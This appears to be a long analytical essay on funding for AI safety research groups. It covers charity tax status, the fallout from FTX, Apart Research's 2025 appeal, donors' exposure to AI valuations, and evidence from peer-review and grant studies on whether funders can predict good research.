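Relying on one donor can also cause tax trouble for an American charity. US law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another status, and most research groups want to be public charities. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income and follow stricter rules, and other foundations must monitor grants to them more closely.

A group usually qualifies as a public charity under the main IRS test, which requires at least a third of its support over five years, including the current one, to come from the public. Government money counts in full as public support, but money from any one private donor, including a private foundation, counts only up to 2% of the five-year total. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* explains that this limit doesn't apply to money from publicly supported charities.

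If a group receives $50 million over five years, the 2% limit is $1 million per donor. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Source | Received | Counted as public support |
|---|---:|---:|
| One private foundation | 40 | 1 |
| Government | 2 | 2 |
| Small donors | 3 | 3 |
| First large individual donor | 2.5 | 1 |
| Second large individual donor | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 8 |

Public support is $8 million, or 16%, about half of what the group needs. The group could still qualify, because the IRS lets a charity with more than 10% but less than a third show from its particular facts and circumstances that it normally receives substantial public support. To avoid relying on that argument, the group would have to raise about $11.9 million more from small donors or government over the five years. By comparison, MIRI's 2025 appeal raised $1.8 million from the public.

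If the $40 million comes from a publicly supported charity instead, it generally counts in full, which raises public support to $47 million, or 94%. The main exception is money that an earlier donor earmarked for the group, which still counts as that donor's. Donor-advised funds usually sit inside public charities, so one rich person can supply most of a group's income through such a fund and the group can still pass the test. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a group has many supporters. FAR.AI's largest recorded payer, the National Philanthropic Trust, runs donor-advised funds.

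According to the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status for the next, and it risks becoming a private foundation only if it fails two years running. New charities can also qualify for their first five years if they can reasonably expect to attract enough public support. A group may sometimes leave an unusually large, unexpected gift out of the calculation. Leaving out the $40 million in the example would raise public support to 54%, because the two individuals' gifts would then count for $200,000 each out of $10 million. A grant that a foundation renews every few years would be hard to call unexpected.

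### What FTX's collapse did to grantees

A group can prepare for a renewal date, but grantees of the FTX Future Fund had no warning when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Those still waiting for promised money mostly had to replace it or do without, and some had already planned their year around it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which was renovating a campus and had paid for much of that year's spending with FTX money, made deep cuts afterwards. Other funders couldn't easily fill the gap, since Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in the area while it decided how far to raise its standards.

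Groups that had already received FTX money didn't know whether they could keep it. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can try to recover payments it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and they have about two years to bring a claim. A recipient who acted in good faith and gave fair value in return has a defence, but a grantee has usually given the funder nothing of comparable value. So a group with $1 million of FTX money in the bank in 2023 couldn't safely count on it to fund future work.

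Some grantees paid back money from FTX. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, settled with the FTX estate for $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. In 2023 the estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety on $6.5 million in payments.

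Having to repay a grant can do more damage than being refused one, because the group may already have spent the money on salaries. It then has to find the money from another donor, who would rather pay for new research. Spreading income across several funders limits the size of any one repayment claim. Checking the funder's finances would probably not have helped much in the case of FTX, which professional investors also trusted.

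### Apart Research in 2025

Apart Research uses weekend hackathons to find people with a talent for AI safety research and then supports them through longer programmes. In the summer of 2025 it asked the public for $954,800 in 21 days, enough to fund it for about 12 months. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed $691,200 for eight full-time staff, $156,000 for programme costs, and $107,600 for overhead and fiscal sponsorship. Apart warned that without the money it might have to shut down or shrink drastically.

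Apart said restricted grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get, but its programme for finding and training people depended on more flexible money, mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. It had been confident of another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had outperformed on its last one, but the fund was itself short of money and turned Apart down. Apart had also expected its income to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and later thought it should have stayed at its mid-2024 size for longer.

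The appeal raised $619,921, or 65% of the target, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* (2026). At the spending rate given in the appeal, this would have lasted nearly eight months, until about March 2026. Apart Research reprioritised its main projects and reorganised its staff. Later in 2025, in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding*, it said it was working at full capacity, with more qualified applicants than it could support, and asked for donations of between $1,000 and $12,500.

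Publicity got Apart through the summer, but I doubt many groups could copy it.

One group had run hackathons, and many past participants were willing to write testimonials and give money. A small group working on theory has few people like that to ask.

### Safe topics and long general grants

Apart also thought that groups with a single technical agenda find it easier to raise money, especially if funders have published calls for that kind of work. Such calls can steer research, because a group that needs money has a good reason to choose a listed topic. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), for example, lists about twenty topics on which the funder invited proposals, from monitoring a model's internal activity to testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

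Critics say this kind of funding favours safe topics, meaning work likely to produce a result or unlikely to embarrass the funder. Most of the topics on the list suit experiments a small team could finish fairly quickly. Foresight Institute prefers projects that can show concrete milestones within one to three years, partly because it expects very capable AI soon. A theoretical programme that might produce nothing for five years would struggle to meet that standard.

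But Open Philanthropy's list also includes theoretical work on how models generalise, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Its successor's biggest known research award went to Resolution, which plans to do a good deal of theoretical work. A shortage of grantmakers may have limited what got funded more than timidity did. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of staff had held back its grantmaking and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Busy grantmakers will tend to pick proposals they can assess quickly, which are often the familiar ones.

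Large general grants that last several years should reduce the pressure to choose safe projects, because researchers can change direction without asking and can survive a failed project. Some evidence for this comes from biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for years at a time and lets them choose their projects. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones on NIH grants. The Hughes scientists produced far more highly cited papers, and also more flops. They may have differed from the others in ways the economists couldn't measure, but more hits and more failures are what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

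The drawback of long general support is that a group can spend a lot of money on the wrong research before it has to explain itself. Resolution's $108 million base grant is 113 times Apart's 2025 budget, and if its research directors choose badly, they can continue for years, while a group on yearly grants would have to answer for its choices sooner. Long general support therefore makes most sense for groups whose judgement the funder already has reason to trust. For an unknown group, a year of general support puts less money at risk and is still better than a project grant that doesn't cover rent.

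### Exposure to a fall in AI valuations

Even a group with several funders may depend on one industry's share prices. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta, which develops AI, and he and Tuna also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These donors and the OpenAI Foundation account for about $1.31 billion, or 71%, of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026.

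Suppose AI companies lose half their value and donors cut their giving in proportion to their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, which has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI stock, would give $125 million less. If the other three donors have half their wealth in AI companies, they would cut their giving by a quarter, or about $266 million. Total giving would then fall by 21%. If all their wealth moved with AI valuations, total giving would fall by 35%. The actual share of their wealth in AI companies is not public, and it depends on whether Meta counts as one.

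In 2022, after a steep fall in the stock market, Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving for the year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. But donors don't have to cut in step with the market, because they can spend down their capital. Coefficient's multi-year commitments should also protect groups like Redwood and Epoch for a while. If donors did make cuts, groups whose grants were up for renewal would suffer first.

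The expected wave of donations from AI company staff would increase this exposure. If it added $2 billion a year, all from AI shares, halving AI valuations would cut total giving by 36% instead of 21% under the milder assumptions above. That would still leave about $2.5 billion, more than the field expects in 2026, so the field would be better off with the new money. The danger is that groups would by then have hired enough people to spend all of the new money.

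Some effects of a crash would help the groups. AI companies would probably hire less, which would make researchers easier to recruit. Safety research might also be less urgent if valuations fell because AI progress had stalled, but they could just as well fall because of high interest rates or a price war while the technology kept advancing. A group with two years of unrestricted reserves would have time to find new donors or wait for existing ones to recover, while a group with eight months, as METR had at the end of 2024, would have to start cutting costs within a few months.

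## Why a grant might signal quality, and what the argument assumes

A research group that needs new donors will usually tell them who supports it already. METR names more than a dozen funders on its website, and FAR.AI listed five when it announced its $30 million. A donor without the time or training to judge the research might take such a list as evidence that the research is good. That inference rests on four premises:

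1. Funders want to support good research.
2. They can recognise it before anyone has done it.
3. They turn down enough weak groups for an approval to mean something.
4. The grant tells an observer something that wasn't already public.

If any of these is completely false, a grant is no evidence of quality. If they are partly true, it is weak evidence.

### Signalling and certification

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a similar inference in hiring. An employer can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Some workers produce 1 and others 2. Education doesn't change what they produce, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

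Either kind of worker gains 1 from the higher wage. Meeting an education requirement of y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. If y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will get the education, so the employer can tell the two kinds apart. If education cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

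Weak groups have to do more work for each grant they win, because their applications fail more often. Suppose a funder approves 60% of applications from strong groups and 15% from weak ones. A strong group then needs 1.7 applications per grant on average, and a weak group needs 6.7. If a grant is worth the effort of more than 1.7 applications but fewer than 6.7, only strong groups would bother to apply.

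Most AI safety grants are worth far more than that. If applying to grantmaking.ai used up $500 worth of time, a group with a 2% chance of an average grant, about $30,000, would still gain by applying. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which pays small firms to develop new technology, probably deters more applicants. According to Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, an application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. If an employee costs $10,000 a month, that is $20,000–40,000 for a first award of up to $150,000, so a firm with a 15% chance would roughly break even at best. (Winners can also compete for a second award of up to $1 million, which makes applying more attractive.)

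In AI safety, then, the funder has to do most of the screening, so a grant is more like a certificate than like education in Spence's model. In *Public Venture Capital*, Lerner sets out this "certification hypothesis" for young technology firms. Investors struggle to tell which firms are good, so good ones may not raise enough money. If government awards went to the good firms, investors could fund them with more confidence.

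Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, found that SBIR winners grew significantly faster than similar firms over a decade and were more likely to attract venture capital. The advantage was especially large in high-technology industries, where outsiders find firms hardest to judge. The advantage appeared only in regions with a lot of venture capital, which makes sense if an award certifies a firm's quality but helps only when investors act on it. Winning several awards did not improve performance further, and Lerner also concluded that the award process had become distorted.

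### Revealing, producing and advertising quality

SBIR winners could have outgrown other firms because the programme picked firms that were already better, in which case the award revealed quality. The money could instead have made the firms better by paying for research they couldn't otherwise afford. Or the award could have brought prestige, which attracts investors and staff whether or not a firm deserves them.

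A donor deciding where to give needs to know whether funders chose groups that were already good or the grants made the groups better. If grants only make groups better, funded groups will do better work than rejected ones, but the donor could get the same result by funding a rejected group.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the rankings of applicants to the Department of Energy's SBIR competitions to isolate the effect of an award. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, and officials ranked the firms without knowing where the cutoff would fall. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good, so a later difference between them comes from the award rather than from officials choosing better firms. A first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. Howell later reported that it also raised citation-weighted patenting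 by about 250%. Howell thinks the awards helped by paying for prototypes and that certification probably doesn't explain the effect.

A European programme allows a more direct test of prestige. The SME Instrument gave small firms grants that mostly ranged from €0.5 million to €2.5 million. Four experts scored each proposal out of 15, with a pass mark of 12. Firms that passed but went unfunded because the budget had run out received a "Seal of Excellence" instead. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) compared firms just above and just below the pass mark for the seal and found almost no difference in how they did afterwards. Firms that won grants produced 15–31% more citation-weighted patents than near-winners and were more than twice as likely to raise private equity. However, the seal may impress investors less than a grant does, and Santoleri and colleagues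 have only indirect evidence on the prestige that comes with the money.

*Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, however, reports that firms which completed a second-phase award were more likely to get venture capital, and treats this as consistent with certification. But those firms had also finished a large funded project, so investors may have been judging that project's results.

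The cutoff studies compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which deliberately removes differences in quality, so they don't show that experts fail to recognise good firms. The firm at the top of the list may be far better than the one at the bottom even if the seal helps neither.

### How much an approval should change an estimate

Suppose 20% of 1,000 groups are strong, and a funder approves 60% of the strong ones and 15% of the weak ones. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safety funders.

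| | Strong | Weak | Share that is strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All groups | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Funded | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Rejected | 80 | 680 | 10.5% |

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a group is strong start at 1 to 4. An approval multiplies them by the ratio of the two approval rates, 60/15 or 4, which makes them even. Only this ratio matters, so approval from a funder who approves very few groups provides no information if the funder approves strong and weak ones equally often.

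If a second funder is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will approve 72 of the 120 strong groups and 18 of the 120 weak ones, so a group with both approvals has an 80% probability of being strong. If the second funder always copies the first, the probability stays at 50%. If it copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the probability is 58%. According to Lerner, venture capitalists often invest only if another investor agrees that the firm is attractive.

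Two AI safety grants often don't represent two fully independent opinions, because funders share evaluators and advisers. Two payments from the same funder can be even less independent. The $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025 included $6.15 million it had already paid out as speculation grants. Counting a group's speculation grant and its later award as separate approvals therefore counts some of the same money twice.

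Observers also rarely hear about rejections. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy warned that a harmful project can eventually get money if it applies to enough funders. Weak projects can get money the same way. If every group in the example applies to five independent funders, 99% of the strong groups and 56% of the weak ones will get at least one grant. For someone who knows only that a group has a grant, the chance that it is strong then falls from 50% to 31%.

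An observer learns much less from a rejection when money is scarce. If 20% of groups are strong, and a funder can afford to support only 15% of the strong groups and 1% of the weak ones, a funded group has a 79% probability of being strong. A rejected group still has a 17.7% probability, close to the original 20%. A donor who avoids groups that an underfunded programme has rejected will therefore miss many strong ones.

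### What funders want

Funders may want something other than good research. Lerner describes the risk that officials will choose firms that would succeed anyway, so that they can claim the credit. AI safety philanthropists have a reason to do nearly the opposite. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy would consider funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. A grant from such a funder doesn't mean that the project will probably succeed.

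A grant can mean that a project is worth trying, even if it later fails. Venture capitalists have historically funded about 1% of the business plans they receive, yet in a sample of 794 investments cited by Lerner, only 22.5% ended with the firm going public, so investors can select carefully and still fail often. Coefficient Giving also looks for people with excellent records, so its grants may be stronger evidence about the team than about the particular project.

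A bigger problem for an observer is that general support may not be for research. MIRI spends more on outreach than on research, and a funder may support it for its outreach.

### Recognising good research in advance

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 US government grants for medical research and found that projects with better review scores had better results. But a critic quoted by Lab Manager called the review system worse than a lottery.

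AI safety grantmakers can be wrong for years without being corrected, because nobody may ever find out whether a piece of research made a catastrophe less likely. Reviewers of cancer research have an easier job in this respect, since they can at least see which drugs work.

Many smaller outcomes are visible within a year or two, such as whether a group finished the project, whether its results hold up, and whether AI companies use its methods. Coefficient Giving asks its investigators to forecast a grant's chance of success and tracks those forecasts over time. This should help its staff improve, though outsiders can't judge how good they are without seeing the forecasts and outcomes. Coefficient Giving thinks past performance predicts future results. If it does, its staff can choose grants fairly well without knowing which research idea will work.

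### Turning enough groups away

Many AI safety funders reject most applicants, but Coefficient usually seeks out groups itself, so there are no rejected applications to count. It is also giving far more than in 2025, with fewer people approving each grant. If a funder became generous enough to approve 90% of strong groups and 80% of weak ones, a funded group in the example would have a 22% chance of being strong, barely above the starting 20%.

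Coefficient in a sense rejects a group when its staff decide not to contact it, although nobody outside can see this. More spending needn't mean lower standards either. A good part of the 2026 money went into much larger grants for groups that Coefficient already knew, such as Redwood and Epoch, which doesn't let weaker groups in. Still, this premise has probably weakened the most since 2024. A first grant to an unknown group is likely to be weaker evidence of quality now than when money was tighter.

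### Telling an observer something new

If a funder relies on public track records, its grants give no new information to someone who has already read those records. Mathematicians can't have learned much about Jacob Tsimerman's ability from Coefficient's grant for his institute that they didn't already know from the Fields Medal.

*Does peer review choose the best science?*, which reproduces part of Li and Agha's paper, offers a way to test whether reviewers add information to the public record. Reviewers have high "value-added" if their scores predict later research after accounting for what the applicants had already achieved, as the scores in Li and Agha's data did. AI safety grantmakers also see private plans and hear from colleagues, so they learn things that the public record doesn't show. Most donors haven't read that record, so a grant may be a useful summary for them even if an expert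 would learn nothing new from it.

The size of a grant can mislead donors who don't look at the details. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI and $548,000 for METR. The three evaluators on its Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's total, while the six on the Main Track recommended only $46,000. METR had broader support, with some from all three tracks. The fund's algorithm also boosted the evaluations of applicants who agreed to take money as matching pledges, as both groups did, so the amounts don't purely reflect opinions about quality.

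### Donations compared with grants

A donation can be as informative as a grant if the donor knows enough and would have turned down a weak group. Most donors have less opportunity to assess a group than a foundation whose specialist staff can spend weeks on it and compare it with others. But individuals spend their own money, which gives them a reason to be careful. Some wealthy donors pay others to do the checking, as Jaan Tallinn does through SFF.

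The best-informed individual donors are probably researchers who have worked with the people they support. They may know who does the real work and which results are shaky, so $5,000 from one of them could be better evidence of quality than $5 million from a foundation that reviewed the group hastily. But they may also overrate their friends. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a donation reflects knowledge or friendship unless the donor publishes reasons, as Manifund's regrantors do.

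The combined opinion of hundreds of small donors could in theory be very accurate if each donor judged a group independently and did slightly better than chance. The roughly 350 people who gave to MIRI's 2025 appeal did not judge it fully independently, because most had seen the same appeal and many had probably read the same book.

The number of donors also depends on how many people read a group's appeal. If 2% of readers give to a strong group and 1% give to a weak one, a strong group with 10,000 readers and a weak one with 20,000 will both have 200 donors. Repeat donors are somewhat better evidence of quality, since they have had time to see what a group did with their money, but some give out of loyalty.

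Having many donors mostly shows that a group is good at reaching the public, so a typical donation is weaker evidence of good research than a typical grant.

### Testing the premises

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders want good research | They stop funding groups whose research disappoints them | Renewals follow publicity or friendship, whatever the results |
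| They can recognise it in advance | Projects they rated highly turn out better in the eyes of judges who don't know the ratings | Ratings don't predict results, or separate panels rarely agree on the same applications |
| They turn down enough weak groups | Rejected groups that find similar money elsewhere do worse work | Those groups do equally good work |
| A grant tells observers something new | Funders' ratings predict results among groups with similar public records | The ratings predict nothing once observers account for those records |

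Funded groups can afford to do more research, so comparing them with rejected groups gives only weak evidence about whether grants signal quality. The first round of grantmaking.ai could support a better comparison, because its organisers published the applications, reviews and decisions. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and 33 received money, so at least 58 were endorsed but not funded, much like the European firms that had a seal but no grant. Another 347 passed the first screening without an endorsement.

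If the endorsed but unfunded projects produce better work than the 347, the reviewers can probably recognise quality, since neither group got money from the round. If the 33 funded projects do much better than the endorsed but unfunded ones, the money probably helped, although the reviewers may also have funded their favourites. Anyone making these comparisons would have to check what the unfunded projects raised elsewhere, because some may have used a public endorsement to find another donor.

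## How well grant reviewers predict good research

Until someone follows up with applicants to grantmaking.ai, the best evidence on whether funders can predict which research will be good comes from public science funding. Government agencies keep reviewers' scores for thousands of applications, and researchers have compared those scores with one another and with the applicants' later work.

### How often reviewers agree

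Reviewers can agree about an application and all be wrong. But if they often disagree about the same application, whether it gets funded depends on which reviewers read it.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) re-created the National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, with 43 reviewers assessing 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent by their own standards, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

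This result is less bad than it sounds, because all the applications were good enough to win funding eventually. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed how much comparing only strong applications matters in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, which used 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. Across all 72, a single review had a reliability of 0.37, meaning that 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the applications and the rest came from the reviewers and chance. When they looked only at the top-scoring fifth or less, the estimates were much lower and sometimes zero, although the reviewers and scores were the same.

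Averaging several reviews makes a score more reliable, because individual errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated that the average of three reviews, the usual number at NIH, has a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviews to reach 0.5. These estimates imply that a single review has a reliability of only about 0.08. The reliability of NIH's actual reviews is probably higher, because NIH eventually funded all 48 applications and the reviewers in the study didn't discuss them.

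Studies that cover the full range of applications find more agreement. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,267 applications made in 2023 to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. The average correlation between two reviewers of the same application was 0.24, where 1 means they rank applications identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.38 between two members of the panels that later met to choose the winners.

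The panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so some of their agreement came from having seen the same reviews. On the other hand, they scored only shortlisted applications, which normally lowers agreement. The average correlation between their scores ranged from 0.23 in one social science competition to 0.51 in one for engineering and physical sciences.

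The largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The table compares its results with those of the others. The last column shows how many reviewers it would take to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good".

| Study | Applications analysed | Reliability of one review | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
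|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all eventually funded | about 0.08 | 36 |
| Thelwall and colleagues (reviewers) | 2,267 | about 0.24 | 10 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 8–14 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72 | 0.37 | 6 |

Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice more of the problems that reasonable people argue about. Differences in reviewers' general harshness explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training or replacing the harsh reviewers would do little to reduce it.

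Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers in a large European research programme. But reviewers can agree without distinguishing between applications. If every reviewer gives every application nine out of ten, they agree perfectly, but the scores are useless for choosing between applications. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers differed least also had the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

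Discussion doesn't clearly help either. In slides on simulated review panels, NIH (2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but different panels that had discussed the same applications agreed no more than expected by chance (−0.05).

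Disagreement among reviewers affects who gets money. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study that simulated redrawing the reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% would have lost it under some of the simulated draws.

### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha studied 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 and found that better review scores went with better results. NIH ranks applications by percentile, and lower is better. *Does peer review choose the best science?* reports that, among grants in the same field and year to applicants with similar records, a score about ten percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Reviewers therefore seem to have been better at spotting exceptional work than average work. They had no detectable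 ability to screen out projects that led to little-cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

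The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of advantage predicted 9.6 more citations, so a ten-point advantage predicted 96 more, about a third of the average that Li and Agha report. But citations to an individual grant typically differed from the prediction by about 600. An agency that makes thousands of grants therefore gains a lot by following the scores, even though a single grant's score is almost useless for predicting whether that grant will do well.

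Unlike Li and Agha, Fang and colleagues also couldn't adjust citations for a grant's age. Older grants have had more time to collect citations, which adds variation that reviewers couldn't have predicted.

The other reason for the difference is that reviewers can be good at sorting all applications and still bad at ranking the best ones, because the best ones differ in merit by less than the reviewers' errors. Suppose each application has a true merit from 0 to 100, and reviewers' scores are typically off by 10 points. Reviewers will almost never score an application worth 40 above one worth 90, but they will score one worth 88 above one worth 92 about 39% of the time.

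Looking only at top-scoring applications greatly weakens the correlation between scores and results. If both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2 across all applications, they correlate at only about 0.1 among the top fifth by score. Scores then explain about 1% of the variation in results, roughly what Fang and colleagues found. So NIH reviewers may still be able to tell good applications from bad ones, but the finding does show that their scores are least useful among the top applications. NIH now has to choose among those, since it funded only 14% of applications in 2013. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and draw lots among them.

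Both studies cover only grants that NIH funded, so neither shows how the rejected projects would have done. Wang avoided this problem by studying papers instead of grants. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects, and Wang looked at how often other researchers later cited 10,625 rejected papers. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, the additional papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations if chosen by best average score than if chosen at random.

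Wang was mainly interested in the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer save an application the others would reject. Choosing papers by how far their highest score exceeded the other reviewers' scores did no better than choosing at random. Choosing by the highest score alone gained 5.6 points, nearly as much as using the average. The S-process is closer to this second rule, since it favours groups that at least one evaluator is excited about.

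Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and finished papers are easier to judge than research plans. The results also concern average citations, while people usually defend golden tickets as a way to find rare breakthroughs. Still, this is the study closest in subject to AI safety, and it suggests that ordinary machine learning reviewers can recognise some good work that is rejected, whether or not it came close to acceptance.

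### Language models as reviewers

Funders with too many applications and too few reviewers have begun to try AI. The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to flag weak applications, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), by Ulf Sandström and Mike Thelwall. Two experts then briefly check each flagged application, and la Caixa skips the full review only if both agree that it is weak.

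Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on the UK applications. Scores from the best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with panel members' scores was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panel members. Given two applications, it would have picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57–61% of the time.

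These figures probably understate what AI can do now. The applications were confidential, so the researchers could use only fairly small models that run offline, and the models were given only two sections of each application. Gemma's correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score was also well below the maximum. With three reviewers per application, a model that perfectly predicted the judgment they shared would correlate with their average at about 0.7.

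Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a more elaborate system, in which AI agents research each proposal and then compare proposals in pairs. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the system identified the ones the funder eventually chose as well as human generalists did. Ranking a year's applications cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual first round. An AI system that searches the literature may find the winners' later work, though, which would contaminate a test on past proposals.

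These tests show that AI can partly imitate human reviewers, whose own predictions are weak. None of them compares an AI's scores with how the research turned out. Partial imitation may still be good enough for a first screening, especially if the alternative is an evaluator who has 20 seconds per application.

Applicants use AI too, and Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, argue that reviewers can now learn less about an applicant from a polished application, so panels may rely more on track records. But a track record partly depends on who received funding earlier.

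### What winning does to the winner

Applicants who win grants usually do better afterwards than those who don't, but they may have been better to begin with. Regression discontinuity is a method for separating the grant's effect from that initial difference. Suppose a funder supports everyone who scores 70 or more, and applicants who score 71 later publish 11 papers on average, while those who score 69 publish 10. A two-point difference on a noisy scale is almost no evidence of a difference in merit, so the extra paper probably comes from the grant.

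Funders don't always follow the line. If 90% of applicants just above it and 20% of those just below it get money, the two groups differ in funding by only 70 percentage points. Dividing the difference in papers by 0.7 gives an effect of about 1.4 papers per grant. The method fails if officials move favoured applicants over the line, and it only measures the effect on borderline applicants. The effect on the best applicants might be larger or smaller.

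*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes how the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) applied this method to NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. They found that winning about $1.7 million from NIH added only one paper to a researcher's output over the next five years, according to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026). Many rejected applicants presumably continued their research with other funding or won a grant on a later attempt.

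Stavropoulou and Viney found something similar in their own study of 814 finalists for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council, half of whom had won. The winners later received much more research money, but overall they didn't publish more or get cited more. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, with no such difference among men. The researchers adjusted for observable differences, such as age and earlier publications, instead of comparing applicants near a funding cutoff, so hidden differences between winners and losers could more easily have skewed their result.

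In the Netherlands, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared early-career researchers who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding. Trattner and LaRosa point out that better research didn't explain the gap. Part of it arose because the researchers who missed out applied less often, and an earlier grant seems to have been an advantage in itself.

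If one slightly higher score can leave two equally good researchers with very different funding histories, a longer list of grants partly reflects luck, and treating each grant as an endorsement can overstate a researcher's merit. A second funder may also have counted the first grant in the applicant's favour, in which case its approval is not fully independent evidence.

In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Wang, Jones and Wang compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. The two groups looked alike before the decision. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

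Survivor selection seems to explain some of the near-miss group's advantage, but not all of it. A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good, and if the weakest researchers left, those remaining would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still came out ahead, but by a smaller margin.

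Perhaps rejection made the applicants who kept working try harder or choose better projects. The regression discontinuity estimate only just reached statistical significance, so it would be unwise to conclude that rejecting people is good for science. But the result is a reason not to hold one narrow rejection against someone who is still working years later.

Small firms seem to gain more from winning grants than academics do. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the study of US energy grants, found that a first award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

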